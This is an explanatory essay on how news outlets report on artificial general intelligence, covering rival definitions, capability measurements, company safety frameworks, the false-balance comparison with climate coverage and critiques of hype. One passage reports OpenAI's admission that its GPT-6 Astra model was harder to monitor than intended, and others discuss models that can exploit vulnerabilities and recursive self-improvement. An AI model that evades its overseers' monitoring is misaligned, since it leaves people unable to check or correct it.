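# How newsrooms should cover artificial general intelligence and its governance

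## What AGI is, who governs it and who reports on it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. The term distinguishes it from narrow systems such as chess programs, which do only one thing well. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people at nearly all cognitive tasks. DeepMind, now part of Google, set out to build AGI in 2010, and OpenAI followed in 2015, according to O'Brien's (2024) Associated Press article, *Big Tech wants to build artificial general intelligence*. Both are frontier AI companies, as is Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, meaning they are among the few firms that train the most capable models. In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era".

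Researchers used the term AGI before companies did. Some computer scientists adopted it in the late 1990s and early 2000s because they thought their field had narrowed to single tasks such as games, as Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* In the same article, the psychologist Alison Gopnik calls AGI "a very good marketing slogan". Both descriptions are fair, since researchers gave the term its meaning and executives later found that it helped them recruit staff and raise money.

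### Definitions of AGI

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Applying this economic test would require observing AI do people's jobs better than people do, across most of the economy. The definition doesn't depend on how the system does the work or whether it resembles a human mind.

A group led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety instead bases its definition on psychology. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing, from a standard theory of human cognition and weights each at 10 per cent. A score of 100 per cent means AGI. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of 2025, scored 57 per cent. It got full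 marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience. The group advises publishing all ten scores, since a system could reach 90 per cent overall and still be unable to store long-term memories. It also rejects economic value as a criterion, because the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent. It uses a separate term, "Replacement AI", for AI that makes human labour obsolete.

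A looser definition requires only generality. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, sees generality and level of ability as two different dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. In a 2023 essay, Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig of Stanford University declared that AGI had already arrived, because language models could by then do things that nobody had directly trained them to do.

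GPT-4, which OpenAI released that same year, counts as AGI by Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's standard because it was one of those general language models. It falls far short by the standard of Hendrycks and his co-authors, who gave it 27 per cent. The two groups could agree on everything GPT-4 could and could not do and still disagree about whether it was AGI.

Aguilera Briones (2026) argues in the preprint *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that more evidence would not settle whether current systems are AGI, because rival definitions measure different things. The preprint tests the claim that these systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against five families of definition. The claim holds under definitions based only on task performance, but not under those based on psychological testing, graded levels of capability or the speed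 of learning new skills. Under economic definitions, it cannot be judged without evidence that AI is replacing labour. One author chose and scored all the definitions, and the evidence on AI systems dates from 2024 and 2025, so the individual results may already be out of date. The argument that the definitions measure different things does not depend on those results.

### What current systems can do

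As of late 2026, the most capable models work as agents, using software tools to carry out tasks in many steps with little human direction. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tracks their "time horizon", the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long skilled humans take to do it. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts it at up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and finds that it was doubling about every 3.6 months. In mathematics, OpenAI announced in September 2026 a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model produced the proof and the public model GPT-6 Astra formalised and verified it, according to OpenAI's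 account as relayed in AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The proof still awaited independent scrutiny at that point.

The same systems do worse where success is hard to check. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI, a research group, gave models tasks from its own office, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and marked the results as it would an employee's. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leading models averaged 65 per cent. A month later, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two newest leaders, and none met the employee standard.

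Benchmarks, the fixed sets of test tasks that developers use to score and compare models, explain part of the gap. Hong, Burnham and Bye point out that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models to the test. The growth in time horizons makes it hard for newsrooms to dismiss AGI as science fiction, but the best models still fall short as office staff, which makes it hard to report AGI as already achieved.

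### What AI governance covers

AI governance is the set of laws, official bodies, company rules and agreements that determine how AI is built and used. Legislatures write the laws, and regulators apply them. The European Union's AI Act, for example, lets officials in Brussels evaluate general-purpose models. Courts rule on lawsuits. In spring 2026, a jury heard Elon Musk's case against OpenAI, which he co-founded.

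Much of the rest of AGI governance happens inside the companies. A company's safety framework is its published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity in OpenAI's framework, meaning it can potentially find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI slowed the release to add safety testing and restricted the strongest cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers, according to the news site Axios (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*).

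No government had to approve that release. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, noted that the American pre-release review is voluntary and expressly not a clearance, and that Europe has no pre-release check. The delay came from a rule that OpenAI wrote and can change. A company's framework is therefore a governance document like any other, and reporters should read it closely and compare it with the previous version.

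Company boards matter for a similar reason. In 2024, O'Brien reported, OpenAI's non-profit board was responsible for deciding when the company had attained AGI. Under the contract then in force, that decision would have denied Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest partner, the right to commercialise the resulting system. A dispute over the meaning of AGI could therefore have had large financial consequences.

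Definitions also matter to legislation. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, told Scientific American that a regulation to fit every definition of AGI is "simply impossible". Companies also revise their own language. OpenAI published new principles in April 2026, and heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes them as shifting emphasis from a future AGI towards present questions of power.

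### Who covers AGI

Reporters on several beats cover AGI, and they treated the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 differently. In *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, Franzen (2026) told readers of VentureBeat, a technology site with a large corporate IT audience, that the more immediate news was a model that could operate office software by itself. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, put the same ability in the headline for Fortune's business readers. Fried, a technology reporter, gave more space to safety testing and to OpenAI's admission that Astra was harder to monitor than the company would like. Constantin looked at the law. Musser, writing for a science magazine two weeks later, had time to ask researchers what "AGI" meant.

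Politics reporters usually encounter AGI through bills, hearings and lobbying. Columnists argue for a position on it. Podcasters and interviewers get executives to talk at length, and others often cite these interviews as a record of what the executives said. For example, when the AGI Society, a research association, examined Brockman's claim about Astra, it quoted him from an interview in Stratechery, a business newsletter and podcast.

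Independent newsletters are now a source in their own right, and they often contain more technical detail and more open opinion than a news desk would permit. Zvi Mowshowitz, whose newsletter covers AI at great length, believes that very rapid AI progress would probably kill everyone. SemiAnalysis, a newsletter with paying subscribers, runs its own tests. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked new models on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology.

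### Where the stories come from

Many AGI stories begin with a company. OpenAI gave VentureBeat its launch materials for Astra in advance and held a closed press briefing on the day of the launch. VentureBeat published its story twelve seconds after 11 a.m. California time, and Axios followed seven seconds later. Such timing is typical of an embargo, in which a company shares material early and reporters agree to hold their stories until a set hour. Embargoes give reporters time to understand a complicated product, but the first stories come out before most independent experts have tried it. Fried's story warned that Astra's performance in the real world remained to be seen.

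Other stories begin with a preprint, which is a research paper posted before peer review, or with a report from a group such as METR. News of either can spread widely within hours. METR published its time-horizon update on 20 November 2026. MIT Technology Review wrote about it, and Newsroom America summarised that article the same afternoon, so its readers were two steps away from the evidence.

Leaks and lawsuits reveal what companies would rather keep private. Hendrycks and his co-authors repeat a report, based on leaked documents, that OpenAI and Microsoft had treated AGI as AI able to generate $100 billion in profit, a definition quite different from the one in OpenAI's charter. The Musk case made Brockman's private journals public.

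Legislative hearings are a less dramatic source, but they leave a written record that reporters can hold companies to years later. Clark (2018) described OpenAI as a non-profit research company in written testimony to a US House subcommittee. He was then OpenAI's strategy and communications director, so this information also came from someone whose job was to present the company well.

### Why the subject is hard to report

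A news story about AGI may combine estimates of recent progress with forecasts in the same paragraph, or even the same headline. In November 2026 METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concluded that a "naive extrapolation" put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human help, perhaps less than a year away. Other researchers can test METR's estimate because it concerns the recent past, but nobody can test the extrapolation to 2027 before a reporter's deadline.

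Disagreement over how to define AGI makes this worse, because a forecast that it will arrive by a given year has no clear meaning until the forecaster says what would count as AGI.

The people who know most also have the most to gain or lose. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the source of that estimate, rests on unusually deep access to the company. In return, Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other AI developers, which is plausible, but reporters still could not inspect most of the basis for the conclusions. Michael Cohen, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told O'Brien in 2024 that "governments only know what these companies decide to tell them", and the same is true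 of newsrooms. Outside experts also have interests. Hendrycks directs an organisation that campaigns on the risk of human extinction from AI, which is worth mentioning when a reporter quotes his definition.

Finally, the facts age quickly. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* showed that after its September launch, GPT-6 Astra led the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering. By mid-November, newer models from both companies had taken the top places. In August 2026, the website for the breadth definition still gave GPT-5's 57 per cent as its latest score. A reporter who quotes that number without its date may present a 2025 model's result as current.

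Critics of AGI coverage disagree about what is wrong with it. Some say AGI is a major, urgent story that most newsrooms still treat as a niche subject. Others say the coverage repeats company marketing and neglects what AI is already doing to people. A third group says journalists have become too hostile to the technology and exaggerate its dangers.

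## The case for covering AGI as a major and urgent story

Shakeel Hashim, who edits the AI newsletter Transformer, thinks newsrooms are neglecting what may be the most consequential story of our time. He made the case in December 2024 for Nieman Lab, a site about the news business that publishes predictions for the coming year. Hashim, in *The media reckons with AGI*, wrote that most journalists greet the subject with "an eyeroll and a scoff", because they take talk of human-level AI for marketing or science fiction. His argument against them has four premises:

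1. The people building AGI are sincere. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told the US Senate that the companies treat AGI as "an entirely serious goal", and many of their staff expected to reach it within two years.
2. Some independent scientists agree with them. Hashim named Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most influential AI researchers. He added that even Yann LeCun of Meta, a long-time sceptic, expected AGI within a decade or two.
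3. The consequences would be very large. AI that could do everything a person can do might automate much office work, speed up science, change warfare and possibly cause a catastrophe.
4. The public has no part in the decisions. Without regulation, a few companies can make choices that affect everyone.

Hashim concludes that journalists should treat AGI as a serious possibility and start a public debate about it now. His argument holds even if AGI is unlikely to come soon. He concedes that AI companies may be wrong, as earlier forecasters were, and asks only that reporters consider both the chance that the companies are right and how large the consequences would be if they are.

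The builders' sincerity is weak evidence that AGI is near, since people can honestly believe something false and also make money from it. But it does count against the idea that executives invented the goal to sell products. In *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up*, Hashim later asked why Anthropic's chief executive made such timid policy proposals if he thought extreme danger was close. He wrote that the mismatch made it easy to dismiss Amodei's warnings as hype.

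Hashim's Nieman Lab essay asked newsrooms to stop dismissing AGI as a marketing stunt and to put far more reporters and money into covering AI. It also asked them to examine what a world with AGI could or should look like, including how police and armies would use it, how it would affect inequality and whether governments are doing enough to prevent a catastrophe. Hashim was then grants director at Tarbell, an organisation that funds AI journalism, so his employer had a stake in the request for more coverage. The essay mentions Tarbell's grants.

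### The evidence that AGI is near

In March 2025 two New York Times journalists went further than Hashim and told their audiences that AGI was probably coming soon. In *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, an episode of his podcast, Klein (2025) said that people from AI companies and from government had been contacting him separately to say they expected AGI within two to three years, and that he thought they were right.

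Klein's evidence was mostly testimony. His guest, Ben Buchanan, had advised the Biden White House on AI and had no job at an AI company. He said the trends he saw in government had looked very clear. Klein had also tried Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that writes analytical reports, on a question about the American constitution and polarised parties. Within minutes it produced a report at least as good as the median report his own research teams could have produced in days. People at firms that write a lot of software told him they expected AI to be writing most code by the end of 2025 or 2026.

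The episode's title is stronger than what Buchanan said in it. He expected something like AGI within the next four years, but was not sure it would quite be AGI. The private calls are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because AI researchers and the officials who follow their work see many of the same results and talk to each other, so their opinions are not independent.

Roose (2025) took a similar position in his technology column *Powerful A.I. Is Coming. We're Not Ready*, which also ran in the Oman Observer as *AI will soon be smarter than humans*. He cited test scores, which readers can check. On a set of very hard competition mathematics problems, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 9 per cent, and o1, released several months later, scored 74 per cent. These results are better evidence than private conversations, but they come from mathematics, where answers are easy to check and AI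 tends to do best.

Roose was also struck that the people closest to the technology were the most worried about it. When he covered social media in 2010, he recalled, nobody inside Twitter or Pinterest was warning that their apps could cause chaos. He granted that AI executives profit from hype but said there were enough credible independent experts to make the case without them. Finally, he argued that preparing too early has little downside. Most of the advice he had heard, such as strengthening cybersecurity and teaching AI literacy in schools, would be sensible even if AGI came in 2036.

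Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies' claims, replied to Klein in *Ezra Klein’s new take on AGI*. He agreed that AGI would matter a great deal but thought Klein was far too certain that it was imminent. Although they disagreed about the timing, they differed little on whether the subject deserved attention.

### The comparison with climate coverage

Hashim supports his case by comparing coverage of AGI with coverage of climate change. In 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen told the US Senate that human-caused climate change was real and potentially catastrophic. According to Hashim, journalists then spent decades presenting the question as a dispute between two sides, and the public and politicians took it less seriously as a result. He fears that journalists are repeating the mistake with AGI.

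The fault he describes is false balance, which means giving two sides equal weight when the evidence or expert opinion is lopsided. Well-meaning reporters can do this because quoting both sides is quicker than checking who is right, especially for a reporter on deadline without scientific training.

*Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) examined coverage of global warming in four leading US newspapers, including the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal. It analysed a sample of 636 from the 3,543 news stories it found from 1988 to 2002. In that sample, 340 stories dealt with whether humans were contributing to warming. About 53 per cent of the 340 gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing and the view that natural variation explained all the warming. Another 35 per cent reported both views but stressed the human contribution, which was closest to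 what scientists were saying.

These figures support Hashim's complaint about false balance, but the year-by-year results do not fit his account of when it began. In 1988 and 1989 the great majority of stories stressed the human contribution, in line with the science of the time. Balanced stories became common only in 1990, as the issue became more political and a small group of sceptics gained prominence in the news. Industry groups later tried to encourage such coverage. In a plan that leaked in 1998, oil companies and their allies proposed to recruit and train sympathetic scientists, and to measure success partly by counting news articles that questioned climate science. For AGI, this suggests that getting the subject onto the front page is only part of the task, since newspapers responded well to Hansen at first but did worse once organised interests contested the science.

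The harm is also less certain than Hashim suggests. Boykoff and Boykoff measured newspaper coverage, which cannot show what readers believed. Inkstain's *The Media and Climate Change* (2005), a blog post, cited repeated surveys in which the American public strongly accepted the scientific consensus despite the balanced coverage.

A later post, Inkstain (2008), accepted that false balance was a real problem but objected that the study confused scientific findings with what governments should do. Of the 367 stories about action on warming that Boykoff and Boykoff examined, 78 per cent gave roughly equal attention to cautious or voluntary measures and to urgent or mandatory ones, and the study counted this as bias too. The objection is good because the choice between voluntary and mandatory cuts is partly political, and reporters should cover several positions on it. The same distinction applies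 to AI. Whether a model can do a certain job is a question of evidence, but whether a country should slow AI development also depends on what its citizens value.

Newspapers improved earlier than Hashim's "decades" suggests. Boykoff's 2007 follow-up, *Flogging a dead norm?*, found that US newspapers still diverged significantly from the scientific consensus on climate change in 2003 and 2004 but less so in the next two years, while British papers showed no major divergence. *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?* (McAllister, Daly and colleagues, 2021) examined 17 newspapers in five English-speaking countries from 2005 to 2019. Of the 2,662 articles that dealt with the causes of climate change, 90 per cent were accurate and about 6 per cent were falsely balanced.

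### Coverage before consensus

The comparison has a more basic weakness. Climate reporters in the 1990s had a measured rise in temperature, a physical explanation for it and a United Nations panel that summarised what scientists agreed on. McAllister and her co-authors cite research finding that 97 per cent of relevant experts agree that humans contribute to climate change. Reporters on AGI have measurements of rapid progress, such as METR's time horizons, but no established theory for determining what level on those measures would amount to AGI.

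Experts also disagree about when AGI will arrive. In the forecasts that Roose and Hashim collected, Amodei expected AI far smarter than people within a year or two, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expected AGI in three to five years, and LeCun thought it might take a decade or two. The technology critic Max Read questioned the concept itself in the Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2025), objecting that AGI has no widely accepted, measurable definition. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell wrote that systems that beat people at advanced mathematics sometimes fail at primary-school problems. Success at one task is therefore weaker evidence of general ability in a machine than in a person.

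A reporter can quote one expert who expects AGI in three years and another who expects it in twenty without creating false balance, because experts are divided on the timing. But measurements clearly show that AI is still improving, so giving equal weight to the claim that it has stopped would be false balance.

Financial interests also differ between climate and AI. Oil companies gained when the public doubted the danger of their product, while AI companies issue many of the warnings about theirs and can profit from the impression that it is extraordinarily powerful. Reporters had good reason to distrust the oil industry's reassurances about climate, but on AI they need to check both the reassurances and the warnings.

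Hashim's side can reply that a very large possible harm deserves coverage before experts agree. There is a precedent in climate policy. Under the 1992 UN climate treaty, which Boykoff and Boykoff quote, governments should not postpone action for lack of full scientific certainty, and covering a danger requires much less certainty than acting on it. Newspapers took Hansen's testimony seriously two years before the UN panel published its first report. In *We're already living in the post-A.I. future*, Wallace-Wells (2025) cites a 2023 survey by the researcher Katja Grace, which found that a third to a half of top AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of human extinction or something equally bad. If newsrooms wait for agreement, their coverage may come too late for the public to influence what happens.

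This reply is good but has two limits. First, large stakes alone do not justify coverage, because anyone can imagine a catastrophe. AGI merits coverage because independent experts take it seriously, measured progress is fast and companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on it. Second, the reply justifies reporting AGI as a possibility, as Hashim asked, but not telling readers that it is about to arrive, as Klein and Roose did.

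### Which expectations events have borne out

Roose forecast that a company would claim to have created AGI, probably in 2026 or 2027, and that people would argue over whether it counted. Both things happened in September 2026, when Brockman announced the "AGI era". The News International's *Why Sam Altman thinks AI singularity isn't as ‘terrifying’ as other tech* (2026) reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said two months earlier that "we are in the Singularity", a hypothetical point at which technological change becomes too fast to predict or control. Roose also expected the arguments over definitions to matter little, which looks wrong because the truth of Brockman's claim depends on which definition a reader accepts.

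Roose expected AGI in 2026, but it has not clearly arrived. In November 2026, the leading public models still fell short of the employee standard in Epoch AI's office tests. Klein's forecast of two to three years runs until March 2028, so it remains open.

Klein also expected AI to affect jobs, and there are signs of that. In February 2026 an opinion column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a sharp drop in entry-level hiring of programmers and cited analysts who blamed AI for a significant share of January's layoffs. The timing fits Klein's expectation, though a fall in hiring can have several causes. His sources' forecast about code has some indirect support. Anthropic said in September 2026 that AI led more than a quarter of its research and development work, according to *Trump’s AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). That figure covers only one company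 and includes work other than programming.

Hashim had said that newsrooms would either meet the challenge of covering AGI in 2025 or leave historic decisions without enough scrutiny. Coverage that year did not move steadily toward treating AGI as a major and urgent story. In August, Wallace-Wells told New York Times readers that AI might change the world but "probably won't remake it", five months after Klein and Roose had told them nearly the opposite.

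Prominent coverage came in September 2026, after Amodei called for companies to slow the pace of AI development, and Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him. Bonilla (2026) reported in *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance*, written for the conservative media watchdog NewsBusters, that ABC and NBC opened their evening news with the warnings. Bonilla thought the two networks were spreading hysteria and helping AI companies get regulation that suited them. In Ireland, Linehan (2026) complained in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* that coverage left readers "uncomfortably short on answers". Hashim had wanted journalists to start the public debate, but company executives started this round.

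The debate has spread well beyond AI companies. Hashim, Irwin and Ford noted that Barack Obama, Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon were all urging their parties to give AI more attention. They cited polls in which 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and 60 per cent wanted the US to slow development even if China got ahead. Yet AI ranked 22nd among the issues most important to voters, about level with crime.

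The public still has little say in these decisions. President Trump rejected the executives' call for a slower pace and federal legislation, and described it as part of a "conspiracy". Altman said that "pacing" did not mean stopping, which left each company to decide whether and how much to slow down.

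## The case that AGI coverage repeats company marketing and neglects present uses

Other critics think AGI already gets plenty of attention, most of it on the companies' terms. They see an executive's prediction of AGI as marketing, and think a newspaper that prints it unchecked is helping to promote the company. Some also believe AGI is impossible or very far off, but the argument does not depend on that belief. Hype usually means claims about a technology, whether hopeful or fearful, that go beyond the evidence. In *Deconstructing AI Hype*, Green (2026), of the University of Michigan, focuses on the effects of the industry's claims and does not rest his case on whether they are accurate. He argues that they concentrate money and power in the AI industry, speed the spread of AI into one sector after another and leave the public with little say over where the technology goes. Hashim also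 worries that the public has no say, but he wants more coverage of AGI, while Green wants people to contest the industry's story.

### How a forecast turns into money and policy

Critics argue that reporters publish companies' claims about the future even though they have no means of checking them. They say these claims then influence policy and help the companies raise money, while the harm that existing AI systems do gets less coverage.

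At President Trump's January 2025 press conference launching Stargate, a plan to invest in AI infrastructure, Masayoshi Son, head of the investment company SoftBank, said AGI was coming "very, very soon". He said superintelligence would follow and solve problems that people had never expected to solve. In the passage quoted in *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025), Son gave no date or definition, so reporters could not have tested his claim. *"CEO Said A Thing!" Journalism* (Bode, 2026) describes the kind of story that often results, in which a reporter repeats a business leader's claim without context, correction or challenge.

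In *Ask Me Anything*, a study of ChatGPT, Bareis (2026) traced the excitement over chatbots through company websites, technology leaders' blog posts and interviews, and New York Times articles. Bareis concluded that powerful promoters and a media frenzy together drove the excitement.

The effect of press coverage on investment and policy is harder to establish. Hanna and Bender say that promises of AGI motivated Stargate and helped motivate a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the House of Representatives passed in 2025 but the Senate soon removed. Large investors also talk to AI companies directly, so it is hard to tell how much the press influences their decisions.

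Critics who say that AGI coverage neglects present harms can point to real cases. Sayash Kapoor, Hilke Schellmann and Ari Sen describe one in *How to report better on artificial intelligence*, their 2023 guide for reporters in the Columbia Journalism Review. In 2016 Epic, a large American health technology company, released a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals used it although no independent researchers had tested it. When researchers at the University of Michigan tested it in 2021, they found that it worked much worse than advertised. Epic stopped selling the one-size-fits-all version a year later, after investigations by the health news site Stat News. A reporter could have asked in 2016 who had tested the tool. But AGI was not yet a regular news topic then, so AGI stories can hardly explain why so few people asked.

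### The eighteen pitfalls

The critics' most detailed evidence about news articles comes from *A checklist of eighteen pitfalls in AI journalism*, which Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, published in 2022, two months before ChatGPT appeared. They explain in an accompanying post, *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*, that they analysed more than 50 articles from the New York Times, CNN, the Financial Times, TechCrunch and VentureBeat. They sorted the recurring faults into four groups.

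| Group | Pitfalls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed comparisons with people | Attributing agency to AI; using pictures of humanoid robots; comparing AI with human intelligence; comparing AI with human skills | CNN used a robot picture for a story about software that finds patterns in financial data |
| Exaggerated, false or untestable claims | Hyperbole; uncritical comparison with historical transformations; unjustified claims about future progress; false claims about what a tool does; wrong accounts of studies; grand terms for ordinary operations | The New York Times supported a claim about machine learning with a study that never mentioned machine learning |
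| Uncritical use of interested sources | Treating company staff as neutral; reusing publicity terms | The Financial Times quoted almost nobody but the makers of an exam-monitoring product |
| Missing limitations | Leaving limitations out; playing them down; presenting critics as mere "skeptics"; ignoring human labour; giving performance figures without caveats; calling AI inscrutable | CNN left until the end an expert's view that the real story was how badly researchers evaluate AI |

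A sentence from a December 2019 New York Times feature shows how to use the list. The feature was about Bakpax, a homework-marking product that shut down in May 2022, and Kapoor and Narayanan found 19 problems in the 1,500-word article. The sentence read, "The system's auto-grader teaches itself how to score." An accurate version would be, "The software marks homework by comparing each answer with a correct answer that somebody has already entered." This removes the false claim that the program learns by itself and shows that people do part of the work. It also gives reporters a reason to ask how the software marks a correct answer in unexpected words.

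Claims about AGI are harder to correct. The checklist includes a Financial Times article that reported Sam Altman's view that AI might matter more than the agricultural, industrial and computer revolutions combined. Nobody knows yet whether it will, but a reporter can add the evidence Altman gave, what he stands to gain and what an economic historian with no stake in OpenAI thinks of the comparison.

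The checklist shows that good newspapers made these mistakes, sometimes many in one article. It does not record how often each mistake occurred across the sample, so it cannot show whether coverage as a whole was too favourable. At the end of their post, Kapoor and Narayanan add that stories about AI wiping out humanity overshadow present problems such as bias, but they offer no measurements for that claim.

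### "AGI" as an excuse

Alex Hanna, a sociologist, and Emily Bender, a linguist, argue that the vagueness of "AGI" is useful to the people who promote it, because executives can collect private investment and public money for something nobody has defined and avoid answering for what their products do now. They cite Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, who said that people should not worry about AI's carbon emissions because AGI would solve climate change.

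The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, made this argument in 2025, calling AGI "the argument to end all other arguments" because a machine that will solve every problem takes priority over any other solution. People who sold earlier technologies as quick fixes had to show how the technology would work, the institute argued, but those promoting AGI need only assert that it will change everything. In the institute's view, governments also get an excuse to do nothing about current AI, since the race to AGI appears to have its own momentum. It argued that technical experts gain authority over fields they do not know, at the expense of people such as nurses, who understand how a new system would affect patient care.

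AI Now cites as a precedent the Strategic Computing Initiative, a Reagan administration programme that spent a billion dollars of public money in the 1980s. Its backers promised general advances in AI and new military abilities, and worried about Japanese competition. AI Now says everyone today regards it as a failure. The case shows that officials will pay for a vague promise when they fear a rival. But the programme's failure is poor evidence about AI in 2026, because systems already do much of what researchers hoped for then.

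The quotations from Schmidt and others show that some powerful people use AGI as an excuse, but not that this is the term's main purpose. Researchers adopted the term before there was money in the field. Either way, reporters can question the excuse directly. If an executive says AGI will justify a data centre's emissions, a reporter can ask how, by when, and what happens to the emissions if it doesn't.

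In the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) interview, Max Read said that reporters who imply that an economically transformative technology is about to arrive help AI companies raise money. Earlier internet products such as Facebook needed ordinary users to sign up, but Read thinks AI companies depend heavily on employers, politicians and investors, many of whom hope to cut labour costs. So in his view, whether AI replaces workers will depend on a small group of people over whom journalists still have some influence. A forecast can therefore do damage even if it turns out wrong, because a manager who believes it may cut jobs that AI cannot yet do. Read thinks journalists can say that AI is powerful without adopting the industry's word for it.

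### Warnings as advertising

Nicolas Kayser-Bril extends the argument from AI companies' promises to their warnings. He is head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decision-making. *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) begins with the American cigarette companies, which decided in 1953 to answer evidence against smoking by asking for more research. He argues that AI companies do something new by talking about existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. In his view, this makes documented problems such as discrimination and deepfakes look small and suggests that only the makers of AI can control it.

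Kayser-Bril's main evidence is a sequence of events in 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act. In March, Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, and none of them observed it. In September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about extinction that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed, and seconds later praised voluntary rules that AI companies had designed. A few months later, according to Kayser-Bril, she pushed to weaken much of the Act.

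The sequence is suggestive, but it does not show that the warnings caused the weakening, and the EU still passed the Act. Kayser-Bril himself thinks executives more likely noticed that the message worked than followed a secret plan. His comparison with the nuclear industry, which he notes always played down the danger of its reactors, also weakens his argument. If frightening the public is usually bad for business, some AI executives may issue warnings because they believe them.

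During the alarm over AI in September 2026, many writers made the same argument as Kayser-Bril. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), wrote that when insiders warn of extinction, they mean that their work is supremely important and needs unprecedented investment. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, wrote that the AI industry itself had imposed the extinction story. Ball's claim goes too far, because scientists outside the companies, such as Yoshua Bengio, share the fear.

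*Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026), written for the campaign group Pull the Plug, complains more usefully that journalists "parrot the round numbers and seldom ask for evidence". By then, Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic because he feared that AI would wipe out humanity, and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, had put the chance at 10 per cent in roughly the next ten years. The criticism holds even if Hubinger is right, since a reporter can still ask how he arrived at 10 per cent and what would change his mind.

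Some of these critics still think AI could be dangerous. In *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, Bode (2026) accepted that rushed adoption of AI could kill people on a large scale, but thought September's coverage was about something else.

The alarm had mixed effects on policy. Stoller (2026), in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, saw a more immediate danger in letting the people who build AI decide how to govern it. But the alarm helped people who want to restrain the companies. Houser (2026), in *The Other AIs*, agreed that awe attracts funding but welcomed the fact that more lawmakers were seriously discussing regulation. She cited a stalled bipartisan safety bill in Congress and new action by states and cities. In the left-wing magazine The Nation, Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, took the reports of danger at face value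 and demanded aggressive regulation.

A warning can help a company raise money, but it can also bring regulation the company does not want. Reporters can best check a warning by comparing it with the rules the company supports, as Hashim did with Amodei.

### What the critics ask reporters to do

Newsrooms have adopted much of the critics' practical advice. In August 2023 the Associated Press (AP) added guidance on covering AI to its Stylebook, a manual that many English-language newsrooms follow. Meir's *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook* says stories about AI tools should aim to explain how a system works, where people use it, how well it performs, whether anyone regulates it, who makes money from it and which communities it may harm. Under the guidance, reporters should check a company's assertions about the power of its technology before quoting them, and should avoid focusing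 "entirely on far-off futures". This leaves room for stories about AGI as long as they are not the only stories.

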